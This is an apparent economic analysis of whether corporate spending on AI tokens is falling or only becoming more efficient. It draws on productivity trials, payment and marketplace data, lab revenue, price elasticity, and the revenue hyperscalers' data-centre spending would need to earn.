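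The choice of measure matters as much as the comparison. Token counts measure spending, so they rise even when an agent repeats work without making progress. Lines of code are little better, as the 17-fold increase in Demirer and colleagues' study shows. Good changes also often remove code. Qi and colleagues found that deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in the speed fixes that maintainers accepted, compared with 15% in those they did not accept.

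Better measures include features that customers use, complaints that stay resolved and the time from a request to a working release. A company should choose them before the test begins and track faults for a few months afterwards. It should also check that teams haven't started splitting their work into smaller pieces, which would raise the count without raising the output.

### Studies of programmers

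Early trials were encouraging. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes one that found a 55.8% productivity gain on a single programming exercise, and later field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks. These trials tested code-completion tools, which suggest the next few lines of code, so they give little idea of what agents can do.

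*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result, with tasks taking 19% longer when developers could use AI. The researchers work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster.

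This trial used models from early 2025, so the 19% slowdown it measured is a poor guide to today's agents. But developers may well still misjudge how AI affects their speed. If a company asks its engineers how much time AI saves them, they could report a saving when it actually slows them down.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of them had taken part before, and AI now cut their time by 18%. It cut the new recruits' time by 4%. The margins of error ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

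METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and some people refused to join the study. One developer avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. A trial that loses such tasks misses the cases where AI helps most. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

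Two studies of ordinary work have much larger samples. In one, described in Engineering Enablement's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill followed 16,223 developers for 43 weeks and compared each person's weeks with one another. Developers completed about 40% more pull requests per hour of coding in the weeks when they used GitHub Copilot most than in weeks without it. The gain levelled off at very high use, as one would expect if the last tokens are worth the least. The study did not assign Copilot use at random, so people may have used it more when the work suited it. The researchers tested for a shift towards easier work and still found the gain.

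*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) is the study closest to a company's own question. It uses records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but firms did not complete significantly more tasks or projects, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The researchers found no sign that firms had responded by including more work in each task.

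Chen and Stratton's finding of "no significant increase" does not rule out a profitable one. A firm that spends $1,500 per engineer needs a gain of about 8% to break even, which is below their ceiling of 12%. Many firms in the data probably paid for cheap seat licences and needed much smaller gains. But a firm that now spends $4,000 per engineer needs 21%, far more than the study found at the average firm, so it would need better agents, better management or unusually suitable work.

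### Profits outside the technology sector

If AI were already making most companies much more productive, the gains should eventually show up in their profits. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has looked for them in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by separating the "Magnificent Seven" technology giants from the other 493. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the giants' profit margins rose from about 15% of revenue to 25%, while the rest stayed at around 10%, according to *AI's productivity gains are years away* (Rogelberg, 2026).

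Margins in individual industries look no better. Apollo (2026) reports that health-care margins have halved since 2015 and that margins at makers of everyday consumer goods remain near 6%. The few improvements look like an ordinary economic recovery. By October, Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* described the financial payoff outside technology as "zero". Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports that Apollo's Torsten Slok also said inflation-adjusted revenue per worker was flat at the S&P 500 companies outside the Magnificent Seven, and that national productivity figures showed no lift from AI.

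These figures don't support a claim as strong as "zero", because companies still spend too little on AI for a moderate gain to be visible. Goldman Sachs estimates that inference costs less than 0.5% of the S&P 500's revenue, according to *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026). Suppose a company with $100 of revenue and $10 of profit spends 50 cents on AI. If the AI brought in twice what it cost, profit would rise to $10.50. Margins move by more than that for many other reasons. Competition may also force companies to pass their savings on to customers. The figures do count against the largest claims, though. If AI returned ten times its cost and companies kept the gain, the margin would rise from 10% to 14.5%, which Slok would almost certainly have noticed.

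Goldman's strategists also searched companies' reports for the second quarter of 2026. Eleven percent of S&P 500 companies quantified AI's benefit for a particular use, such as coding or customer support, but only 2% quantified its effect on earnings. Companies that had measured a productivity gain had about the same earnings growth as the others. That comparison is more informative than the sector margins, although companies that report such gains may differ from the rest in other ways.

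Executives are somewhat more positive. In an Accenture survey that Estrada describes, 23% reported widespread and sustained business value from AI. The other 77% may include many whose AI works well in one department, which wouldn't count as widespread. But the 23% were giving an opinion, and they may be wrong, as the developers in METR's first trial were about their own work. Accenture also sells advice on getting more value from AI, so a low figure helps its business.

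### The argument about delayed gains

Earlier technologies also took a long time to pay for themselves. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a line that Slok has applied to AI, according to Fortune (2026). Companies had to buy the machines and then learn to organise their work around them. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because costs come early and results dip before they rise. Slok wrote that AI might or might not follow it.

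Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank agrees with Slok about the present but is more hopeful about the future. Rogelberg quotes Reid as saying that companies will need "a number of years" to embed AI properly, and that no other technology in Reid's career has had such potential for productivity. Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, also expects AI investment to pay off eventually in higher productivity and profits. A former head of the research firm IDC, Crawford Del Prete, sees early signs of productivity gains that have yet to reach the figures, in an interview with Vellante (2026), in *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?*

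The comparison with computers shows that gains from AI could be delayed, but not that they will come, since a technology that never paid for itself would look the same at this stage. A more specific argument is that the studies are out of date, because Chen and Stratton's records end in March 2026 and more capable agents have appeared since then.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares people randomly assigned to use either an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Claude Fable 5, to speed up a program for training AI models. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $120 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $432, which would pay for many extra tokens. This was a pilot on a single technical task with a clear score, so ordinary office work might benefit much less.

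Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the AI lab Anthropic and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative. An AI lab is also about the most favourable setting for such gains, with expert users and plenty of work that a computer can score.

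Better agents will help other companies most if they also take over some of the checking. In the model above, an agent that writes code faster adds almost nothing once people are the bottleneck, but one that reliably tests its own work would reduce theirs. Slok doubts that this will carry over to business in general, where, in words Lichtenberg quotes, "intelligence is mostly judgment".

### Temporary or lasting cuts

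A company that caps its AI spending because it went over budget may still consider AI worth buying. Suppose it sets a monthly limit of $1,500 per engineer and then finds that its engineers finish 15% more work. That gain is worth $2,880 per engineer a month, so the finance department has good reason to raise the limit in the next budget. If the gain is only 3%, worth $576, the department should lower the limit and keep it low.

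Lower prices reduce the gain needed to break even. If routing cut the cost of the same work by 42%, as in the previous section's example, the $1,500 bill would fall to $870 and the break-even gain would drop from 8% to 4.5%. Some uses that lose money today would then be worth keeping. But while the company would have a reason to keep using AI, it wouldn't need to spend as much on it as before.

How companies pay for AI also affects how long they can wait for results. Goldman found that roughly two-thirds fund AI by moving money from existing budgets, most often those for software and staff. They can do this for a while without proving a return, but each further increase takes money from something else a manager wants to keep. Slok already sees mainstream companies treating tokens as a cost that reduces margins, while start-ups backed by venture capital keep spending more.

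The cuts could therefore be temporary in engineering, where most of the measured gains are, and lasting in departments that mainly used AI to automate emails. Ali Ansari, who runs the model-training firm Micro1, told Axios that AI so far "only works for coding". That is probably too harsh, but if it were even roughly right, the AI labs would depend on a small part of the workforce for their revenue. Investors are counting on much broader gains. Slok (2026), *AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector*, argues that the whole value of AI companies rests on the promise that margins at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 will eventually rise.

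## Telling a spending slowdown from more careful spending

A company can spend less on AI by giving it less work or by having a cheaper model do the same work, and news reports tend to describe both as a cut in AI spending. They often describe slower growth in spending, or a move from one AI lab to another, the same way. Of these four changes, only giving AI less work means that companies want less AI.

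Suppose a company's agents did 100,000 tasks last quarter at $3 each, and it paid the whole $300,000 to one lab. The table shows four things that might happen next.

| Next quarter | Tasks | Cost per task | Total bill | Paid to the original lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives AI less work | 70,000 | $3.00 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| It does the same work more cheaply | 100,000 | $2.10 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
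| Its growth slows from 50% a quarter to 10% | 110,000 | $3.00 | $330,000 | $330,000 |
| It moves half its work to another lab | 100,000 | $3.00 | $300,000 | $150,000 |

The first two rows produce the same bill, so nobody could tell from the invoice which one had happened. The lab loses revenue in three of the four rows, but the company does less work in only one. Real companies also make several of these changes at once. Uber held its AI spending steady from April while it moved work to cheaper models and its agents made more requests.

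### Price times volume

A company's spending on tokens is the average price it pays multiplied by the number it uses:

total spending = average price per token × number of tokens

Spending is token use multiplied by average price, so the percentage changes in the two can't simply be added. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid token use rose 79% from October to November while the average price fell 39%. Multiplying 1.79 by 0.61 gives a rise in spending of about 9%, which matches the reported 8% apart from rounding. Subtracting 39 from 79 would give a rise of 40%, which is far too high.

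The most widely quoted figures come from the consulting firm Bain, which found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number consumed "grew by 4.5 times". If companies used 4.5 times as many tokens at half the price, their bill rose to 2.25 times its former level. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the increase as 450%, which would mean 5.5 times as many tokens and a bill 2.75 times as large. Bain probably meant the smaller figure, but spending more than doubled on either reading.

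The average price can fall even if no seller cuts its prices, because buyers can switch to cheaper models. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in Ramp's data, the most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. If those models cost $1.50 per million tokens and the others $0.30, that shift alone would lower the average price from $0.94 to $0.84. Kharazian told Fortune that both this shift and the labs' price cuts lowered the average.

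A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower cost per task. Bain estimates that token prices fall roughly tenfold with each generation of models, but it often sees the cost of a task stay flat. Customers move to the newest model instead of saving money with the old one, and agents use more tokens as they take on harder work.

### The Jevons argument

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led people to burn more coal, because steam power had become cheap enough for many new uses. Apollo's Torsten Slok sees the same pattern in AI. Slok wrote, as quoted by Rogelberg, that when tokens get cheaper, companies "don't spend less but instead run more AI agents". If this is right, companies' efforts to lower unit costs don't threaten the labs.

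Whether it is right depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. (Economists write it as a negative number but often drop the minus sign.) For large changes, a formula with natural logarithms works better:

elasticity = ln(new volume ÷ old volume) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

The next table shows what happens when the price halves.

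| Elasticity | Tokens used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.50 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 2.30 times | 1.15 times |
| 2.17 | 4.5 times | 2.25 times |

After a price cut, companies use more tokens if their elasticity of demand is above zero, but they spend more money only if it is above 1. Soaring token counts therefore don't prove that the data centres will pay off, because token use can rise while spending falls.

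The last row of the table uses Bain's figures and gives an elasticity of 2.17, which would be very good news for the labs. But the calculation attributes the whole increase in tokens to the lower price, although agents also spread that year and many employers pressed their staff to use more AI.

Suppose companies would have tripled their token use in 2025 even at the old price, tripling their bill. The bill actually rose to 2.25 times its former level, so the price cut made it 25% smaller than it would have been. Price then explains only a 1.5-fold increase in use, an elasticity of 0.58. Bain's figures fit this scenario as well as they fit Slok's, because nobody observed what companies would have done if prices had stayed the same.

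Slok's other piece of evidence is weaker. Rogelberg reports that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, citing an index from Silicon Data, a firm that tracks the prices of chips and tokens. But despite its name, the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* measures a blended price in dollars per million tokens, not total spending. If it doubled, companies were paying twice as much for an average token, perhaps because they had moved to more expensive models. That is close to the opposite of the Jevons story, in which prices fall and use rises.

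The same confusion could mislead people in the other direction. CFi.CN's *LLM支出指数周降7% 成本拐点显现 AI算力需求持续攀升* (2026) put the index at $0.89 in early November, down 7% in a week. A reader who mistook the index for total spending would conclude that companies had cut their AI budgets by that much.

### Estimates of elasticity

Most of the estimates for 2026 come from the model marketplace OpenRouter. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between the week of 5 January and the week of 16 November, paid token use grew 44-fold, the average price fell 83%, and spending grew 7.6-fold. By the formula above, the elasticity was about 2.2, almost the same as in Bain's figures for the year before.

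EconoTimes reports that the elasticity fell steeply within the year, though, from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to 16 November. The first figure can't reflect price alone, because halving the price would then make people use 45 times as many tokens. It must also include the spread of agents, new customers and anything else that raised use that spring. The fall to 1.2 may therefore mean that this other growth faded while customers' response to price stayed much the same.

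In the latest four weeks of the data, the price per token fell by about 28%, token use rose 39% and spending barely changed, which puts the elasticity at about 1. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, is right that the elasticity is falling, but it is not yet close to zero, as his phrase "falls ever closer to zero" suggests. If customers had not responded to the lower price at all, and nothing else had raised their use, spending would have fallen by about 28% too.

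Ramp's figures give a higher estimate of elasticity. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, an investor's analysis (Tunguz, 2026), finds that token use among Ramp's customers grew 11.1-fold while their spending grew 4.7-fold. Tunguz puts the fall in price at 43%, but the two multiples imply a 58% fall and an elasticity of about 2.8. Tunguz still considers it an open question whether cheaper tokens will bring in enough revenue to pay for the data centres.

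Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, is more sceptical, arguing that prices have been falling almost as fast as use has grown. Google now processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but a 99.7% fall in the price per token would cancel out the effect of that growth on revenue.

A temporary discount on a few models is a better test of the effect of price, because fewer other things change in a few weeks. In the summer of 2026, OpenRouter offered lower prices on Terra and Luna, the cheaper versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that their share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from rivals.

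Shares add up to 100%, so these figures alone can't show whether customers used more AI overall. But OpenAI's token volume on OpenRouter roughly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, which implies that total traffic grew by only around 15%. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the discount. A lab that cuts its prices can therefore see a large rise in its own usage even if total usage barely changes. If all the labs cut their prices together, they can't all gain share.

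None of these numbers isolates the effect of price on demand across the whole market. Those that cover most of a year are probably too high, because they include the effect of the spread of agents as well as that of cheaper tokens. The most recent ones are close to 1, so further price cuts may add little to sellers' total revenue unless companies also find new work for AI.

### Surveys

Surveys produce the most alarming numbers, but these are also the least useful. In *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, Kelly (2026) reports Cloudera research which found that 89% of organisations had scaled back or been forced to redesign their AI plans this year because of token costs. The headline shortens this to 89% that "have scaled back AI deployments", leaving out the redesigns.

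Redesigning a plan could mean adopting almost any of the measures in the previous sections. A company that adds a router or changes its default model has redesigned its plans because of token costs, and it may then use more AI than before. Even "scaled back" is ambiguous. A company that spent $2 million last year, planned to spend $10 million this year and settled for $6 million has scaled back its plans but still tripled its spending.

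Cloudera also sells data and AI software to large companies, so a finding that nearly everyone has trouble with token costs suits its marketing. The 89% is good evidence that token costs now affect how companies plan, but it doesn't show whether their total spending rose or fell. A survey that collects dollar amounts, as the Atlanta Fed's did, is much more helpful for that.

### Card and invoice data

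Payment records show companies' actual spending rather than their own accounts of it. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 24% a month on average. Growth had to slow at some point, because two more years at that rate would have multiplied spending by another 169.

Growth in AI spending has slowed a great deal. Kharazian reports that AI spending across Ramp's customers rose 1.65% from September to October 2026, reaching a new peak. At that rate, it would grow by about 22% in a year. The average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month, so if both figures cover the same purchases, these businesses used about 29% more tokens for almost the same money.

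Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, says competition from cheaper models is one force pushing spending down. The most advanced models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up slightly from 67.7%, so the move towards cheaper models may have paused.

Engineering teams now spend less on AI than they did at their summer peak, which is the closest any group comes to a real decline. But their use of AI is still rising, so they seem to be paying less for each piece of work. Higher spending on customer support has made up some of the difference, although Kharazian thinks customer chatbots are likely to run on cheap, fast models.

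Companies outside the most enthusiastic group have also increased their spending. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) puts spending by the top 10% of firms at roughly $650 per employee in July. By October it had risen 23% to $801, though it was flat in October itself. The median firm's spending rose 6% that month, an increase of only 93 cents per employee.

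Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. If those firms cut their spending by 10%, this revenue would fall by 8%, and the other businesses would have to spend 40% more to make up for it. Because most of these firms are venture-backed, a bad year for venture capital could hit many of them at once.

The top 1% cut spending per employee in August, but only briefly. In September, Kharazian described the fall in token prices as a "crack in the AI thesis", and prices continued to fall.

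Ramp's customers also differ from the labs' customers as a whole. Spending on Anthropic by Ramp's customers grew 0.5% in October, while Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 14%, from $71 billion to $81 billion, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Most of Anthropic's growth that month must have come from outside Ramp's data, such as from large corporations, foreign customers or sales through cloud providers.

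### Token traffic

Token counts are available every week and respond quickly to new models and prices, but they are a poor measure of spending because cheap tokens count as much as expensive ones.

Total AI use can rise because of one cheap model while use of the others falls, as a week of OpenRouter data shows. CFi.CN reports that traffic rose 3% to 193.6 trillion tokens in the week before 3 November. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, grew by 43.3% and reached 24.8% of the total. It added about 14.5 trillion tokens, more than twice the increase in the total, so the use of all other models together fell by about 6%. The number of requests also fell, by 4.7%, so each request used about 8% more tokens on average. The same week could therefore support an optimistic reading based on traffic or a pessimistic one based on requests.

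OpenRouter's data probably exaggerates how quickly ordinary companies change supplier. Roytburg reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp pay for open-source or Chinese models. Kedrosky still finds OpenRouter useful for seeing the direction of spending, because most of its users are developers and others who are keen to use the best models. If even they stop spending more, less eager customers are unlikely to make up the difference.

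### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

The labs' revenue covers far more customers, but it combines business and consumer spending, and each lab's figure also depends on how well it competes with the others.

OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, which implies it had expected about $62 billion. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

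Both statements can be true because they cover different months. The third quarter ended on 30 September, just as the flat period began. The doubling helps explain how OpenAI reached $50 billion, but it doesn't show what business customers did in October and November. In Ramp's data, spending on OpenAI rose only 2.1% in October.

The Journal's report at least partly blames the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" some aspects of it and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 for coding instead. According to Huxiu, GPT-6.2 Astra took 5.9% of spending on OpenRouter in the week to 3 December, compared with 23.9% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at the same point after its launch in September.

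However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, when its revenue had already been flat for more than six weeks. A disappointing model can explain why growth didn't resume in late November, but not why it stopped in October. Competition fits the dates better. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, and the model accounted for 33.4% of OpenRouter spending in its fourth week. Google followed on 13 October with Gemini 4 Argon, at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price.

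OpenAI's price cuts also worked against its revenue. Roytburg reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid OpenAI fell 38% between 1 August and early September, to 48 cents per million tokens. OpenAI needed to sell them 61% more tokens to earn the same amount. Anthropic's average price fell 22%, to 90 cents, so it needed to sell only 28% more.

Annualised revenue can also be unreliable. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its figure. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in December that annualised advertising revenue had grown from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month. But Huxiu notes that the higher figure came from Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year in the United States. OpenAI presumably sold about $8.2 million of advertising that day and multiplied it by 365.

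Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter, reaching about $17 billion, about 1.7 times OpenAI's. Its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter, according to Fortune's account of the company's securities filing.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
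| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

A company's percentage growth rate often falls because the company has become larger. Here the dollar increase also shrank, so the slowdown was real. But growth of 47% a quarter, if sustained for a year, would still more than quadruple revenue, and few people would call that weak demand without comparing it to the previous quarter.

Growth may have slowed most towards the end of the quarter. The quarter's revenue of $17 billion equals $68 billion at an annual rate. If Anthropic had grown steadily, its annualised revenue would have reached about $82 billion by the end of September, instead of $71 billion. The August price cuts could explain the gap, although Anthropic may calculate its annualised figure differently. October's rise of 14% returned growth to a pace of about 48% a quarter.

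OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose 8% in October, from about $121 billion to $131 billion, if OpenAI's was flat all month. The total is rough because the two labs record sales through partners differently. But OpenAI's flat revenue looks more like a loss of market share than a fall in customers' overall spending. Some of Anthropic's growth may also have come from moving customers to metered billing.

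Like Ramp's data, Anthropic's filing shows how much spending depends on heavy users. Huxiu reports that business users who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. Among Claude Code users, the top 5% spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. Uber's monthly limit for one tool is also $1,500, so a similar cap at other large companies would affect some of Anthropic's most valuable users.

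### Cloud growth

Cloud revenue shows no slowdown. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Azure's revenue grew 48% in the quarter to September. It reached $33.17 billion, above the $32.32 billion analysts expected, in the first quarter for which Microsoft gave the figure in dollars. Google Cloud grew 103%. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) links both companies' cloud growth to demand for AI.

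These are audited companies with many customers, but their growth lags behind changes in what those customers want. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes the chief executives of Alphabet and Amazon, who both said in the second quarter that they could not meet demand. A cloud operator with a waiting list grows as fast as it can open data centres. If some customers lose interest, the waiting list gets shorter but revenue keeps rising for a while.

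Part of the growth also comes from the AI labs, which have committed years in advance to pay for computing, whatever their own customers do. The labs use much of it themselves. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, according to Huxiu. That work keeps chips busy and adds to cloud revenue, but no outside company pays for it. Azure and Google Cloud also sell plenty of ordinary storage and computing. Their growth rates are good evidence that data centres are full today, but much weaker evidence about corporate budgets.

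### What would show a true decline

By early December the evidence pointed to slower growth, cheaper tokens and customers moving between labs. A fall in corporate demand would look different in several ways.

- Companies would finish fewer tasks with AI. A smaller bill for the same number of tasks only shows that they have become more efficient.
- Total spending in payment data would fall for at least three months in a row, even after late transactions arrive.
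- Token use would stop growing while prices continued to fall. Flat spending with rapidly rising use, as in October and November, doesn't meet this test.
- The combined revenue of the labs and the hosts of open-weight models would fall. One lab's bad quarter could simply be another's good one.
- Large customers would commit to lower minimum payments when they renewed their contracts, and would not replace them with spending elsewhere.
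- Cloud operators would stop reporting shortages, and the rent for AI chips would fall across most types. In November, EconoTimes reports, chip rents rose.

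## How much revenue the data centres need

Corporate spending on AI can keep growing and still fall short of what the data centres cost. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

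| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon's two figures aren't directly comparable, because the quarterly one includes finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit, while the plan counts only cash. But Amazon's (2026) cash-flow figures imply net purchases of about $211 billion over the 12 months to September, so $220 billion for the year looks realistic. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion for the quarter, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. It spent less partly because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late, and its finance chief,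 Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

### What the totals include and leave out

Some of this money has little to do with AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion (65%) of the $78.7 billion spent in the third quarter. But Amazon attributes most of the past year's $94.8 billion increase in purchases to AI, and Google told investors that the vast majority of its spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI.

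The four companies' totals also leave out much AI construction. Meta has a 20% stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will rent the finished sites starting in 2028 and 2029. Its partners will pay the other $33 billion or so, which won't appear in Meta's capital expenditure. The totals also exclude neoclouds. The research firm Gartner (2026) counts all providers worldwide and expects them to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

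### From construction costs to required revenue

A data centre pays for itself if its revenue covers the cost of running it, replaces the equipment and buildings as they wear out, and gives investors a return on their money:

required revenue = (yearly depreciation + yearly return) ÷ (1 − running costs as a share of revenue)

This estimate starts from $730 billion, the midpoint of the four companies' spending plans. It assumes that 60% of the money buys equipment that lasts five years and 40% buys buildings that last twenty. It also assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year, and that electricity, staff and repairs take 30% of revenue. The second column shows the result if the equipment lasts only three years.

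| Yearly amount | Equipment lasts five years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of $438 billion of equipment | $88 billion | $146 billion |
| Depreciation of $292 billion of buildings | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| 10% return on $730 billion | $73 billion | $73 billion |
| Running costs | $75 billion | $100 billion |
| Required revenue | $250 billion | $334 billion |

The owners need this revenue every year for as long as the equipment lasts, and it covers only what they build in 2026. If they spent another trillion dollars on construction in 2027, they would need a further $343 billion a year, for a total of nearly $600 billion a year.

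The assumed mix of equipment and buildings is close to Google's. Its finance chief said about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres with lives of seven to 40 years. If all four companies had Google's mix, with equipment lasting six years and buildings still lasting 20, they would need about $236 billion a year.

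This method somewhat overstates the need, because it charges a 10% return on the full $730 billion every year even though customers gradually pay that money back. A loan with equal yearly payments avoids the problem:

yearly payment = outlay × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the return and n the number of years. For the equipment, the payment comes to $116 billion a year, and for the buildings $34 billion. After allowing for running costs, the owners would need $214 billion a year instead of $250 billion, or $301 billion if the equipment lasted three years.

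Other simplifications make the estimate too low. Owners start paying for a new data centre before customers rent it, and each year of delay adds roughly 10% to the amount the rent eventually has to cover. If a quarter of the capacity stood empty, the owner would have to charge about a third more for the rest. The method also ignores taxes and assumes that running costs fall in line with revenue, but electricity and staff costs wouldn't do so if an owner had to cut its prices.

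AI revenue doesn't have to cover Amazon's warehouses, however. If 35% of Amazon's yearly spending goes to businesses other than the cloud, as it did in the third quarter, excluding that $77 billion lowers the revenue needed from $250 billion to $224 billion.

Whatever the exact figure, the revenue needed is that of the companies that own the data centres. Final customers would have to spend much more, because only part of what they pay reaches those companies. Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If all the money came through labs with similar costs, customers would have to pay the labs about $430 billion a year for the data centres to receive $250 billion. That is more than three times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in October, which was $131 billion. If customers instead paid software vendors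 that passed on 60% to the labs, as in the first section's example, they would have to spend about $720 billion a year.

### How long AI chips stay useful

Assuming the equipment lasts three years instead of five adds $83 billion to the required revenue. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the hyperscalers of assuming lives that were too long. He argued that new Nvidia chips arrive every two to three years, yet the companies had been lengthening the period over which they spread the cost of their computers. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and so overstate their profits.

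Depreciation on the $438 billion of equipment in the example would be $73 billion a year over six years, or $146 billion a year over three. A company that assumes six years reports $73 billion more profit in each of the first three years and $73 billion less in each of the next three. The total cost is the same. But if the company buys more equipment each year than the year before, it always has more new equipment than old, so its reported profits stay higher than they would with the shorter life.

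Nvidia replied in the same month that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they use them that long, and that the A100, released in 2020, was still in heavy use. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that all of its A100s were booked. When a contract for some newer H100 chips ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Both companies have an interest in long chip lives, but the price a customer paid is better evidence of how long chips stay useful than the date of Nvidia's next product.

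Data-centre operators disagree about how long servers last. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own assumption to five and a half years. The two companies buy similar chips, so at least part of the difference must come from judgement or from how each company uses the chips.

Burry is probably right that new chips quickly reduce the value of old ones, but the old ones can still be worth running. Suppose a server rents for $20 an hour and costs $2 an hour to power and maintain. Its rent could fall by almost 90% before the owner would do better to switch it off. It could be replaced sooner if the site has no spare electricity, because a newer server could do several times as much work with the same power.

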